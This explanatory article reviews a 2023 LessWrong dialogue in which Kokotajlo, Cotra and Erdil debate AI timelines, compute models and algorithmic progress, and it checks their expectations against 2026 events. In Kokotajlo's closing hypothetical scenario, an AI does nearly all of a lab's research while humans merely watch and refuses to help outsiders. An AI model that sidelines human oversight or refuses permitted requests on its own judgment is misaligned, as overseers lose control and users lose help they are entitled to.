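# The 2023 LessWrong AI timelines dialogue between Ege Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra

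## What did the three participants forecast?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of capability or impact, usually "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The date matters to people who work on the risks of AI because it determines how long governments, companies and researchers have to prepare. Well-informed people's estimates differ by decades. On 10 November 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted a dialogue there between three such people, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil.

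Habryka writes in *AI Timelines* that each participant had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject and that they still disagreed substantially. He had them debate it in writing for three hours and moderated the discussion. The first part of the dialogue is mostly between Kokotajlo and Cotra, and the second is mostly between Erdil and the other two. Several threads break off because someone had a more promising idea or time was short.

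Kokotajlo was then on a capabilities team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so he was helping to build the technology he was forecasting. He believed there were plenty of improvements still to find in current algorithms, but because of his job he was hesitant to go into detail. Erdil worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

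All three have since changed jobs. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced Erdil as a researcher at Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo as one of the authors at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. Cotra is on the technical staff of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Her staff page, METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, lists her field as the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

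### The two questions

Habryka wanted questions precise enough that the three could not talk past each other, and settled on two. The first, from a slide deck of Cotra's, was the year in which AI systems would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". This remote-work question took up nearly all of the three hours. The second was the year in which "the energy consumption of humanity or its descendants" would be 1,000 times its 2023 level.

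The remote-work question uses the words "be able to", so it is about what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. If a system that could do the work of nearly every remote accountant, programmer and translator existed tomorrow, the question would resolve tomorrow, even if all of those people still had their jobs. Cotra noted in passing that her probability for such systems held whether or not they had been deployed everywhere. Erdil expected that even a perfect digital copy of a productive human being would take a few years, perhaps as much as a decade, to transform the economy, because people would not start using it at once.

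The word "current" limits the question to jobs that existed in 2023, so jobs invented later don't count. "Fully remote" excludes nursing, plumbing and other physical work, so the question can resolve without any progress in robotics. The 99% threshold is high enough that a system able to take over nine in ten remote jobs would fall short, even though it would greatly disrupt the economy.

The thousandfold rise in the energy question would take much more than capable AI. World energy use in 2022 was about 180 petawatt-hours, roughly ten times the figure for 1920, so a thousandfold rise means three more tenfold increases. That would be an average of around 20,000 terawatts, about an eighth of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Power stations, factories, mines and perhaps industry in space would have to be built at an unprecedented pace, and governments would have to allow it. AI could do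 every remote job in the world for decades without energy use coming close to that level.

Kokotajlo expected AI that could do remote work to lead fairly soon to explosive growth in energy use. In a reply to a reader's comment on the post, he guessed that AI would first be able to do remote work and then, probably within the same year, all work, including physical work, though replacing the workers would take longer. He expected the growth in energy use to come from an economy redesigned by very large numbers of superhuman AI systems. Erdil was most sceptical of this step because he distrusted arguments with such wild conclusions, and the group soon agreed to set the energy question aside.

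Habryka did not think either question captured the risk from AI very well. He guessed that most people expect both events to happen later than what they have in mind when asked about their timelines. So someone who forecasts 13 years for remote work could still expect something alarming much earlier.

### The medians

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For the remote-work question the three gave these:

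| Participant | Median, from November 2023 | Calendar year mentioned in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | around 2037 |
| Erdil | 40 years | around 2065 |

The calendar years do not match the intervals exactly, which suggests that all three participants treated the numbers as rough estimates. None of the three dates had arrived by December 2026.

Cotra's forecast is much closer to Kokotajlo's than to Erdil's in years, but almost exactly between them in proportion. Her figure is a little over three times Kokotajlo's, and Erdil's is a little over three times hers. Proportion is arguably the better way to compare such forecasts, since the difference between 4 and 13 years affects more plans than the difference between 40 and 49.

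Erdil's median date for remote work becoming automatable was 40 years away, in the 2060s, but this was the midpoint of a forecast spread over a couple of centuries rather than a prediction for that decade. Kokotajlo asked him why the remaining engineering should take decades after 2030, and why 30 years rather than 300 or 3. Erdil replied that 30 years was only his median, and that he saw a one-third chance of its taking more than 75 years and a one-fifth chance of more than 175. He did not make clear whether he was counting from 2023 or 2030, though the difference matters little over such long periods. Together with his 40-year median, these figures leave only about a one-in-six chance of its taking between 40 and 75 years. When asked to justify the date, he said this was hard because he was giving the betting odds he would accept on intuition.

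Cotra's distribution was also wide. She put about 25% on AI being able to replace 99% of remote jobs within three or four years, which is roughly Kokotajlo's median scenario, and about 15% on a world that developed as slowly as Erdil's median scenario or more slowly, leaving about 60% for everything in between. She said that she and Kokotajlo therefore differed by only a factor of two on his median scenario, and that it is very hard to argue about 25% versus 50% because one modest piece of evidence that only one person has would explain the difference.

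The dialogue opens with graphs of all three distributions for both questions. Habryka warned that the graphs were very rough, meant to show only the broad differences, and especially unreliable at the far left and far right. The figures that Erdil and Cotra wrote out in the discussion are therefore better evidence of their tails than the curves are.

Habryka asked the three how far their forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Kokotajlo admitted he was assuming that nobody would delay it by more than a year. Cotra had made a general allowance for delays, which covered deliberate slowdowns as well as the regulation and corporate caution that any important technology attracts. Erdil thought such factors could matter, but his allowance was mainly for obstacles he had not thought of. The three medians are therefore forecasts of slightly different things. Kokotajlo's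 is close to a forecast of how fast AI would advance if nobody intervened, while the other two include some allowance for delay.

### The compute-centric model

All three used the same kind of model as a point of reference, including Erdil, who only half believed it. A compute-centric model turns the question of when transformative AI will arrive into two questions about quantities. "Compute" here means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which researchers count in FLOP. In outline the method goes like this:

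1. Estimate how much training compute it would take to produce transformative AI with today's algorithms. Nobody knows, so the estimate is a probability distribution, usually one that covers many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
2. Project how much compute developers will be able to use in each future year, given what chips cost and how much money companies will spend.
3. Adjust for better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. Compute adjusted in this way is called effective compute.
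4. The chance of having transformative AI by a given year is then the chance that the requirement is no larger than the effective compute available in that year.

The third step makes a large difference over time. Erdil's best guess, which Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed with, was that better algorithms had been doubling effective compute about once a year. Ten years at that rate would have the same effect as a thousandfold increase in hardware.

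In the model, disagreements about the first step that sound small also lead to large disagreements about dates. At one point Kokotajlo treated four orders of magnitude of training compute as equivalent to about ten years of progress, or two and a half years for each. He also said that his estimate of the compute required was centred a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. If "a few" means three, that difference alone would account for seven or eight of the nine years between their medians.

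Cotra had built the best-known model of this type. Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, a wiki page that reproduces a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten. The report goes by the name of Bio Anchors, short for biological anchors, because it takes its estimates of the compute required from biology. One anchor is the human brain: if a brain performs a certain amount of computation, perhaps a machine of similar ability needs a similar amount, and one can work out what training such a machine would cost. As Kokotajlo recalled the sum, it multiplies three things together:

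- the computation the model performs each time it runs
- the number of examples it has to learn from, which for a model larger than a brain would be many trillions
- the length of each example, in seconds of experience

The last of these depends on what one thinks the AI has to learn. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, while running a company gives it after months or years. Cotra's report had separate cases for short, medium and long tasks. By Kokotajlo's account, the average example in the medium case lasted between ten thousand and a million seconds, so training would take that many times more compute than with one-second examples. In 2020 Cotra put most of her weight on the medium and long cases. By 2023 she had largely come to think that training on short tasks, plus a lot of tinkering, was the default route, and she preferred to ask how many more half-generation jumps between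 GPT models it would take.

Another anchor is the computation needed to repeat the evolution of human intelligence, which looks like an upper limit on what anyone could need. Erdil had once found this limit quite solid, but later noticed a gap in the argument. Intelligent observers exist only on planets where evolution produced them, so Earth's history may be an unusually lucky run, and a typical run might need far more computation. When he worked through the details, the correction turned out not to matter. He brought it up because he had missed it the first time, and he took that as a reason not to trust his own reasoning about such models too far.

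The original version of Cotra's model did not properly account for AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo had been using what he called his own scrappy guess at the size of that effect, but he mostly switched to Tom Davidson's takeoff model when it came out. In that model, AI starts to help with research well before it can do everything a researcher does, and this help produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Kokotajlo expected this to happen in stages. In 2023, tools such as ChatGPT were making engineers slightly faster. Later, every researcher at a leading lab would have a team of virtual engineers that worked at ten times human speed and sometimes made silly mistakes. In the last and steepest stage, something like a million AI agents would do the research in parallel while humans watched. Including this effect makes the forecast dates earlier, because the final stretch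 of progress is no longer limited to the pace of human researchers.

Kokotajlo called Cotra's model, with the extensions by Davidson and Epoch, the best available. In 2020 he had looked at about half a dozen alternatives, including surveys of AI scientists, extrapolation of world economic output and inference from stock prices, and they seemed worse the more he thought about them. He still gave them a little weight.

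Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back on something like Davidson's model and judge that it had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure of that, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote work. His 40 years came from the worlds in which the model leaves out something important. In those worlds he saw no other clear path to human-level AI, so he fell back on the long timescales he thought reasonable for a technology that is possible but that nobody has a concrete plan for building. By rough arithmetic, if the compute-centric half of his forecast included almost no chance of more than 75 years, the other half would have to include about a two-thirds chance of more than 75 years and a two-fifths chance of more than 175.

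## Why did they disagree?

All three participants were looking for cruxes, points of disagreement that would change someone's overall conclusion if settled. Kokotajlo and Cotra pictured much the same route to transformative AI, in which people build agents out of large language models with a lot of tinkering. Kokotajlo remarked that he and Cotra seemed to agree qualitatively and disagree quantitatively, and Cotra thought this was basically right. They differed, for example, over how much compute and how many years of tinkering it would take. Erdil doubted that their picture was complete.

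### Compute and the overhang

Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute required was lower than Cotra's, mainly because he gave less weight to the comparison with the human brain and thought an AI could learn to do long tasks while training almost entirely on short ones.

The second reason makes a large difference to the amount of training needed. He claimed that if a model trained on 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, it would then need only 100 million examples, or even fewer, of tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days). If each next-moment example counts as one second, the short tasks come to 100 trillion seconds of experience, and so do the long ones (100 million times a million). Adding the long tasks would therefore only double the amount of training, whereas making all 100 trillion examples that long would multiply it by a million.

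Cotra had accepted most of this by 2023, but she still expected to need a larger model and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did, partly because language models were poor at learning new things on the job and tended to fail on strange or deliberately hostile inputs. She compared this with self-driving cars. Five or ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or adversarial situations, and dealing with those took bigger vision systems and a lot more work on the cars. Kokotajlo answered that a large group of AI agents could make many errors as long as it noticed and recovered from enough of them. Cotra agreed, and said the question was whether that would take more than four years.

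Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about how far GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was from a system that could work as a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times human speed. Kokotajlo did not believe the gap was as large as ten years and four orders of magnitude of training compute. That gap seemed roughly right to Cotra, who pointed out that four orders of magnitude was less than two full GPT generations, so the resulting model would fall short of GPT-6.

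Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed partly about how far AI would get before growth in compute slowed. In 2023 AI companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on existing chips. Forecasters call this room to grow a compute overhang. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, more compute would require new data centres, new chip factories and more chipmaking machines, so progress would slow. She gave a 25% chance that remote work would become automatable before this slowdown, as in Kokotajlo's median scenario. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would come before the overhang ran out.

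As an example with invented numbers, suppose the overhang has three orders of magnitude left, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until the overhang runs out and by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year afterwards. The slower rate is what would result if better algorithms doubled effective compute every year and hardware did not grow.

| Illustrative forecaster | Orders of magnitude still needed | Years during the overhang | Years after it | Total wait |
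|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low requirement | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 years |
| High requirement | 6 | 3 | 10 | 13 years |

The second forecaster's requirement is twice as large in orders of magnitude, but the wait is more than four times as long, because the last three orders of magnitude take ten years instead of three. These totals resemble the real medians of 4 and 13 years partly because of the numbers chosen for the example, but Habryka had this mechanism in mind when he suggested that the overhang might exaggerate how far apart the two were. It also means that a modest cut in Cotra's estimate of the compute required would move a lot of probability into the next few years.

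A commenter on Habryka's post raised a different problem, which was that a model that costs hundreds of times more to train might also cost hundreds of times more to run. If a training run cost 300 times as much as GPT-4's and the price of output rose in proportion, 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) would cost $18 instead of six cents. The reply was that developers would split the extra compute between more data and a bigger model. With about 20 times the data and 15 times the size, an hour of the AI's work might cost about $15 instead of $200. Labs would pay far more than that for an engineer who worked at many times human speed.

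### Trust in the model

Erdil gave a model like Davidson's only even odds of being right. Trusting such a model half as much can produce a much later date than Cotra's, not just a slightly later one.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster sees an 80% chance of AI that can do remote work within 40 years if Cotra's model is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If the forecaster gives the model even odds of being right, the overall chance is half of 80% plus half of 20%, or 50%, so the median is year 40. For year 13, Cotra's median, the same forecaster might give a 50% chance if the model is right and 5% if it is wrong, or about 28% overall. The forecaster can therefore think the model is as likely to be right as wrong and still have a median 27 years later than Cotra's. With 75% confidence in the model, the chance by year 40 would be 65%, and the median would come well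 before then.

Erdil considered 50% a fairly high probability to give one class of models in such an uncertain field. He thought they could easily be missing something important, even if any particular thing they could name was unlikely to be it. He also recognised that greater uncertainty alone does not make a forecast later, because one still has to pick a typical timescale. He fell back on a long one, but he did not find it plausible that AI would still be out of reach after 300 years of hardware and software progress, since the growth in compute alone would make things possible that look infeasible over 20 or 30 years. His forecast depends heavily on the choice of timescale, and he offered less argument for it than for his doubts about the model.

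These doubts came from Erdil's distrust of arguments for wild conclusions, such as a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years. He thought one could tell a compelling story either for or against such a rise, and he found it hard to judge how much either story should convince him. Kokotajlo thought that models, or debates between people with different views, were better guides to whether a conclusion was true than how wild it seemed. Erdil replied by comparing his approach to fractional Kelly betting. Gamblers use the Kelly rule to decide how much of their money to stake when they think the market's odds are wrong. A fractional Kelly bettor stakes only part of that amount, in case the market is right.

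These two positions are more compatible than they sound, because Kokotajlo was comparing ways of finding an answer, while Erdil was asking how far to rely on an answer he could not check. Erdil said this caution had also widened his forecast for remote work, though by less. He gave little weight to the stock market's apparent lack of concern because he thought it hard to tell what prices would look like if investors did expect AI soon. The group moved on without settling the matter.

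Cotra thought he was giving compute too little credit. In her view, the idea that enough compute leads to powerful AI deserves more weight than any single route, because it covers many of them, from agents built on language models to a simulation of evolution. At worst, she argued, one could have started at 50–50 between the view that AI gets more and more interesting as compute grows and the view that it stays uninteresting however much compute there is, because researchers are missing deep insights. Recent progress should then move a person strongly towards the first view. She added that everyone who had come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting had used compute to do it, and that the roboticist Hans Moravec was "looking super good right now".

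Erdil's second-hand understanding was that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If that happened in 2037 instead, it would have taken 49 years rather than 22, and Erdil did not consider that very accurate. Part of the disagreement was that Cotra was crediting Moravec with foreseeing when AI would become interesting, while Erdil was checking his date for human-level performance.

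Erdil's other reply is a stronger objection to Cotra's argument. He also expected more compute to make AI more interesting, even if scaling never led to human-level AI. If so, both of them would have predicted the progress up to 2023, and that progress is only weak evidence for either view. Better evidence would be whether AI gains the abilities that Erdil thought compute might not provide, especially the ability to handle unfamiliar work.

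### Transfer and specialised AI

Cotra said language models had generalised further than sceptics in 2020 expected, and that bigger models did better, but that they had nothing like the human ability to transfer what was learned in one domain to a very different one. She illustrated this kind of transfer with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. Humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah, and the same genes produce a brain that can build rockets and run companies.

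They were also weak at in-context learning, which means learning something new from material supplied during use, without retraining. Cotra had never been impressed by the usual demonstration with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, in which a user gave it a few English sentences with French translations and it then translated another. GPT-3 could already use both languages, so it learned only that the task was translation. GPT-4 was a lot better and could pick up the rules of new games. Cotra still thought its in-context learning was well below human level, and suspected this was related to why AI agents had failed in tests at jobs like setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

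Erdil had seen reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe, even though the full solution might well be in its training data. He thought this kind of weakness was an important reason why a much bigger training run would not produce AI that could replace people across the economy. He admitted that the reports were weak evidence. One reader who tried the game found that GPT-4 played fine, while another spent about an hour failing to get it to play optimally. Erdil worried that similar gaps might turn up whenever someone tried to put AI in a person's job. He expected AI to help engineers a great deal within ten years without being able to do everything they did. It might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complex code, or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue.

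Cotra shared his doubts about transfer, which surprised Habryka. She was unsure whether it would improve greatly over the next few years and leaned slightly towards no. But she thought AI could speed up AI research without it. She expected the first system that could replace an OpenAI engineer to have instincts for coding, much as a grizzly bear has instincts for catching salmon. A prehistoric baby brought up today could learn to code, but she did not expect the system to learn quickly to hunt antelope if given a body. It would be good at AI research because its developers had trained it for that work. She thought the knowledge it had absorbed from human writing during training would help make up for its poor learning, as would an external memory where it could store lessons it had reasoned out in words.

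On this view, weak transfer need not delay progress for long. Once specialised systems have made research much faster, that research can produce AI that learns as flexibly as people do, and Cotra expected all of this to happen within a few years. Erdil did not expect the abilities to separate like this, and was surprised by the idea of a system that could automate AI research but not the other work of running an AI lab. This seems to explain his disagreement with Cotra better than transfer does, since they mostly agreed about transfer. Cotra conceded that relying on specialised systems might leave a lot of awkward gaps, and said this was why she found Erdil's slow scenario plausible.

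Kokotajlo accepted that the deficiencies were real, but he expected them to shrink rapidly over the next few years and did not think they would block progress in the meantime. He thought an AI with poor research judgement could still save a lot of time by doing the engineering. He saw the clumsiness of early systems as support for his view, because it left so much room for improvement.

Steve Newman, a reader, made a more specific objection in the comments on Habryka's post. To replace nearly all remote workers, AI would have to complete software projects that take a skilled person a week, and Newman thought language models lacked the necessary long-term memory and ability to work by exploring, trying things and revising. Developers had workarounds for both, but he considered them too rigid for messy real-world projects. Kokotajlo agreed that human-level AI would require progress on both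 abilities, but thought a few years of tinkering might well make the workarounds good enough. He said he would admit he had been totally wrong about something if four years passed without significant progress.

Habryka asked how much extra engineers would help if most progress came from adding compute. Kokotajlo thought that roughly half of past progress had come from better algorithms. He guessed that with the AI engineers he had described, his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster. He expected this to be enough for a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research enough to produce very rapid progress even with roughly the same stock of chips.

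This argument depends on his low estimate of the compute required. He said that if he still believed human-level AI needed a model with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), he might expect AI engineers to use up the easy improvements and then stall until bigger computers arrived. Cotra agreed that there were better algorithms to find, but doubted that a system which seemed to be doing an engineer's job would immediately make research ten times faster. She thought each half-generation of GPT had probably taken hard work on many problems, from handling long texts efficiently to keeping thousands of chips busy. She expected the tenfold speed-up, and later a hundredfold one, to come after labs had spent time fitting the new systems into their work and changing the work to suit them.

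### Delay and Hofstadter's law

Cotra had been surprised by how long it took to turn impressive models into useful products. The products of 2023 were about as good as those she had naively imagined for 2021. The participants used the word "schlep" for the tedious practical work of turning a model into a product, such as making it reliable enough for people to depend on. Cotra thought Kokotajlo might be seeing how something could be done and concluding too quickly that it was only a few years away. But she also counted him among a few people who had been more right than she was in 2020 about how transformative AI would be built and how fast things would move. In a later comment under Habryka's post, she wrote that she had once again overestimated how much use people other than programmers would get out of AI.

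Kokotajlo admitted that he had wrongly assumed at least one lab would eagerly pursue the fastest route to human-level AI. None had done so as quickly as he expected, but he thought this pushed his dates back by only a few years and did not change how much compute was necessary. He said the bottleneck for the next five years might well be practical work and the labs' conviction rather than compute. He called this "a bit of a scary conclusion", presumably because a company can change its mind much faster than the world can build chip factories.

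Kokotajlo also disagreed with Cotra about why there were so few products. He thought it was because products take time to develop and find customers, rather than because the models lacked the ability. This matters because unreliability counts against an early date on the remote-work question, while slow adoption does not. Kokotajlo expected AI labs to use AI engineers long before the rest of the economy did, and thought those engineers could do much of the remaining practical work themselves. Cotra agreed that the labs would get the tools first, but still expected them to have a lot to figure out before they had anything equivalent to a human OpenAI engineer.

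The participants also argued about how hard it would be to double the speed of AI research. One objection to Kokotajlo was that doubling it might be like taking AI's economic value from $100 billion a year to $10 trillion, which is much harder than going from $1 billion to $100 billion. Kokotajlo replied that the difficulty depended on when the doubling was attempted. He thought it would be easy in 2023 because so much spare compute and so many easy improvements were available.

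Another of Cotra's arguments did not rely on any particular obstacle. If the question is whether something will take four years or longer, uncertainty on almost any point favours "longer", because there is so little room for it to happen sooner. One of the others wondered why the same reasoning would not apply to 20 years. Cotra did not think that would be insane, but said there were many more examples of big, difficult changes across society over 20 years than over four.

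They also disagreed about how much time to add to a forecast for unexpected delays. Hofstadter's law is that things take longer than expected, even when one allows for this. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for it, and Erdil thought the same of hers. Erdil usually multiplied any forecast by some factor, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. The two methods give similar results for short forecasts, since doubling two years gives four and adding three gives five. But for a 20-year forecast, doubling gives 40 years and adding three gives 23.

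Kokotajlo argued in his defence that Hofstadter's law applies to plans. People who imagine a series of steps tend to overlook things that will go wrong, but people who extend a trend do not make that mistake. For example, Moore's law is the long exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, and nobody halves its slope to be safe. He regarded the early scenarios for AI as plans and the later ones as closer to trends, so he multiplied the time only for the early ones. He could easily imagine success in 2025, about two years away, and doubled those two years to get 2027.

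The distinction between trends and plans is reasonable, but it applies to less of a long forecast than Kokotajlo suggested. A trend in compute can be used to predict how much compute there will be, but not how much a remote accountant's job requires or how long it takes to make a capable model reliable. Those parts of the forecast look more like plans. Trends can also change, and Cotra expected this one to slow when the overhang ran out. On the other hand, Erdil defended multiplying mainly as a default for all forecasts, and doubling a forecast of several decades is a very large correction to make by default. Kokotajlo was open to the idea that he had allowed too little for delays and should move his median a few more years later, but he found it very implausible that he should move it by 15 years.

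## Which of their expectations have come true?

None of the three median dates has arrived, but the participants also described what they expected to happen before then, and three years is long enough to check much of it. Some of these statements are better tests than others. Erdil wrote his in the dialogue. Two of Cotra's come from an early 2025 comment recalling her earlier expectations, but she was reporting her own misjudgements, so she probably didn't make them look more accurate in hindsight. Kokotajlo's most detailed statement was a scenario he sketched to see how the others would react, so it needs to be judged separately.

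| Who | Expectation | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2028 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Erdil | One AI lab earns around $30 billion a year | 2033 | Happened about seven years early |
| Erdil | Training runs reach 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP | 2028 to 2033 | Not yet due |
| Erdil | AI is valuable but does not transform the economy | 2033 | True so far, not yet due |
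| All three | Better algorithms double effective compute each year | Continuous | Too low |
| Cotra | A single training run costs tens of billions of dollars | Late 2026 to late 2027 | Looks unlikely |
| Cotra | Agents master tests made of tasks up to a few hours long | 2026 | Happened about twice as fast |
| Cotra | A consumer agent books and shops well enough for her to use | Around the end of 2024 | Late |

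### Erdil's median world

Erdil described a future in which AI grows steadily more useful but the economy changes little. Companies would scale up their training runs for five to ten years until they ran short of chips, and software progress would slow at the same time. AI would generate images more reliably and make fewer mistakes on complicated code. By 2033 the AI industry would resemble the tech industry of 2023.

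Erdil thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in five years, but it took only 20 months. Progress in mathematics then went far beyond anything he had described. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Other AI researchers also expected this to take much longer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for a result of that kind was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

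Revenue beat his forecast by even more. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September 2026, more than double Erdil's number for 2033. That figure scales up a recent period to a full year, so a company growing this fast will have taken in less over the previous twelve months. A reader who reviewed Habryka's post in early 2025 had anticipated this. AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year, and OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024, so simple extrapolation gave about $30 billion for 2026. Even *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario that Kokotajlo later helped to write, had the largest company at only $38 billion by September 2026.

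Erdil's broader claim, that AI would be valuable without transforming the economy, has held up so far. Todd sees no large effects yet on GDP or employment. This is only weak support for Erdil, because most forecasters expected the same at this point, and Kokotajlo's scenario had no economic upheaval before its final stage either. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $100 billion a year by July 2026, but that is only about a thousandth of world output.

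In a 2026 comment, Erdil judged that his predictions about the median world had been consistently too bearish because he had hedged against scaling hitting a bottleneck. This fits the even odds he gave the compute-centric model, which made his median world a compromise between worlds where scaling kept working and worlds where it stalled. Such a compromise will look slow if scaling keeps working, even if the odds were reasonable when he gave them. But the last three years are evidence against the bottleneck having been close.

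### Compute and algorithms

The three participants' shared estimate that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute each year now looks too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Cotra saw a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute between GPT-4 and an AI engineer. Better algorithms alone would take about 13 years to close that gap at one doubling a year, and about five years at the sixfold rate.

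Erdil had warned that a single number for algorithmic progress is a simplification. A new training method might help greatly with mathematics but hardly at all with keeping track of a long project, so a sixfold gain on benchmarks doesn't necessarily bring every remote job closer to automation at the same speed. But if the number is even roughly right, all three assumed too slow a rate of progress, which made their forecasts too late.

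Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP. In 2023 Erdil had said algorithmic progress was significantly slower than compute growth. Kaplan's account is closer to the view of Kokotajlo, who expected algorithms to become the main source of progress once AI engineers were at work. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

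Erdil's main claim about compute is still untested. He did not expect even a 10^30 FLOP training run to produce AI that could substitute for people on most tasks. Such a run would use more than ten thousand times as much compute as the runs for most of the 2026 Claude models. Progress since 2023 has come from much smaller runs, so it doesn't show what a run of that size would produce.

It also makes Cotra's forecast of training runs costing tens of billions of dollars by late 2027 look too high. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $200 million. Other companies may train larger models, and this estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but a run would have to cost about 50 times as much to reach even the bottom of her range. On these figures, Anthropic reached the 2026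 frontier without reaching the point at which she expected progress to slow.

### Cotra's expectations for agents

Around the time of the dialogue, Cotra launched a programme to fund new benchmarks for AI agents, made up of tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. Agents were just starting to manage tasks of a few minutes, such as searching a file system. She expected them to be about halfway to mastering the new benchmarks by the end of 2024 and to master them during 2026. Progress had followed a similar pattern on MATH, an earlier benchmark of mathematics problems released in January 2021. AI was halfway to mastering it by June 2022, and the rest took roughly another year.

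By early 2025 Cotra judged that AI agents were progressing almost twice as fast as she had expected and could already do self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours. One commenter disputed this, citing results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In a test by government AI safety institutes, models failed all ten attempts at nearly every challenge that took people more than 40 minutes. Another commenter replied that the human times came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary security specialist might need hours for the same challenge. The two could not agree on how much slower an ordinary specialist would be, a common difficulty with measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people.

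METR's later results make that dispute look minor. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. At the start of 2026 the longest time horizon it had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra conceded in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The time horizon at 80% success reached three hours in April, which most of the forecasters Todd looked at had not expected until December.

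The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for the best models. Its set contained 19 tasks that take humans more than eight hours, and METR had estimated the human time for 14 of them instead of measuring it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts, but only four every time.

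The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR's tasks leave some details open, as real tasks do. For software tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% time horizon between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, and the horizon at 90% reliability much lower.

Cotra added that "a task that takes a year" may not mean very much, because most year-long software projects consist of many smaller jobs that different people can do at once. An agent that could reliably handle two weeks of work might therefore manage far longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She did not think this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if it works even fairly well, time horizons could rise sharply soon after agents can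 handle two-week tasks.

But Cotra expected AI to become useful for everyday tasks sooner than it did. She had predicted that a product able to book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping would arrive at about the same time as agents that could handle half-hour coding tasks. By early 2025 agents were well past that level in coding but still useless to her. In 2026, one person in a renewed discussion of the dialogue still used AI mainly as a chatbot and did not trust it with household admin.

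This unevenness is roughly what you would expect if Cotra and Erdil were right that AI transfers skills poorly between domains. But AI companies had also been slow to take an interest in agents and cautious about letting them act freely, so it is not clear proof. Kokotajlo was less troubled by the missing assistants. In 2021 he had predicted that they would arrive at the beginning of 2026, and he expected widely useful ones only a year or two before superintelligence.

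### Kokotajlo's six stages

Late in the dialogue, Kokotajlo listed steps that could take AI from its 2023 level to superintelligence in under three years, and asked the others how much each one would change their minds.

| Stage | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 2024 | A lab releases a better model than GPT-4 that reads screenshots and produces keystrokes and mouse clicks. It has some new abilities but is not very reliable at them. |
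| 2 | Q3 2024 | The lab trains it to be a general-purpose agent. People leave it running in the background to write documents and debug code, and it causes a stir like ChatGPT's. |
| 3 | Q1 2025 | A still bigger model arrives, with better software around it. It plays board games and some video games decently on the first try. |
| 4 | Q3 2025 | A newer model learns continually from its customers' tasks. Millions of people treat it as a coworker and give it their passwords. Researchers at the leading labs are reportedly about twice as productive. |
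| 5 | Q1 2026 | The next version does basically all the machine learning research at the company that made it, while people watch and make suggestions. It refuses to help outsiders with such research. |
| 6 | Q3 2026 | Superintelligence arrives. |

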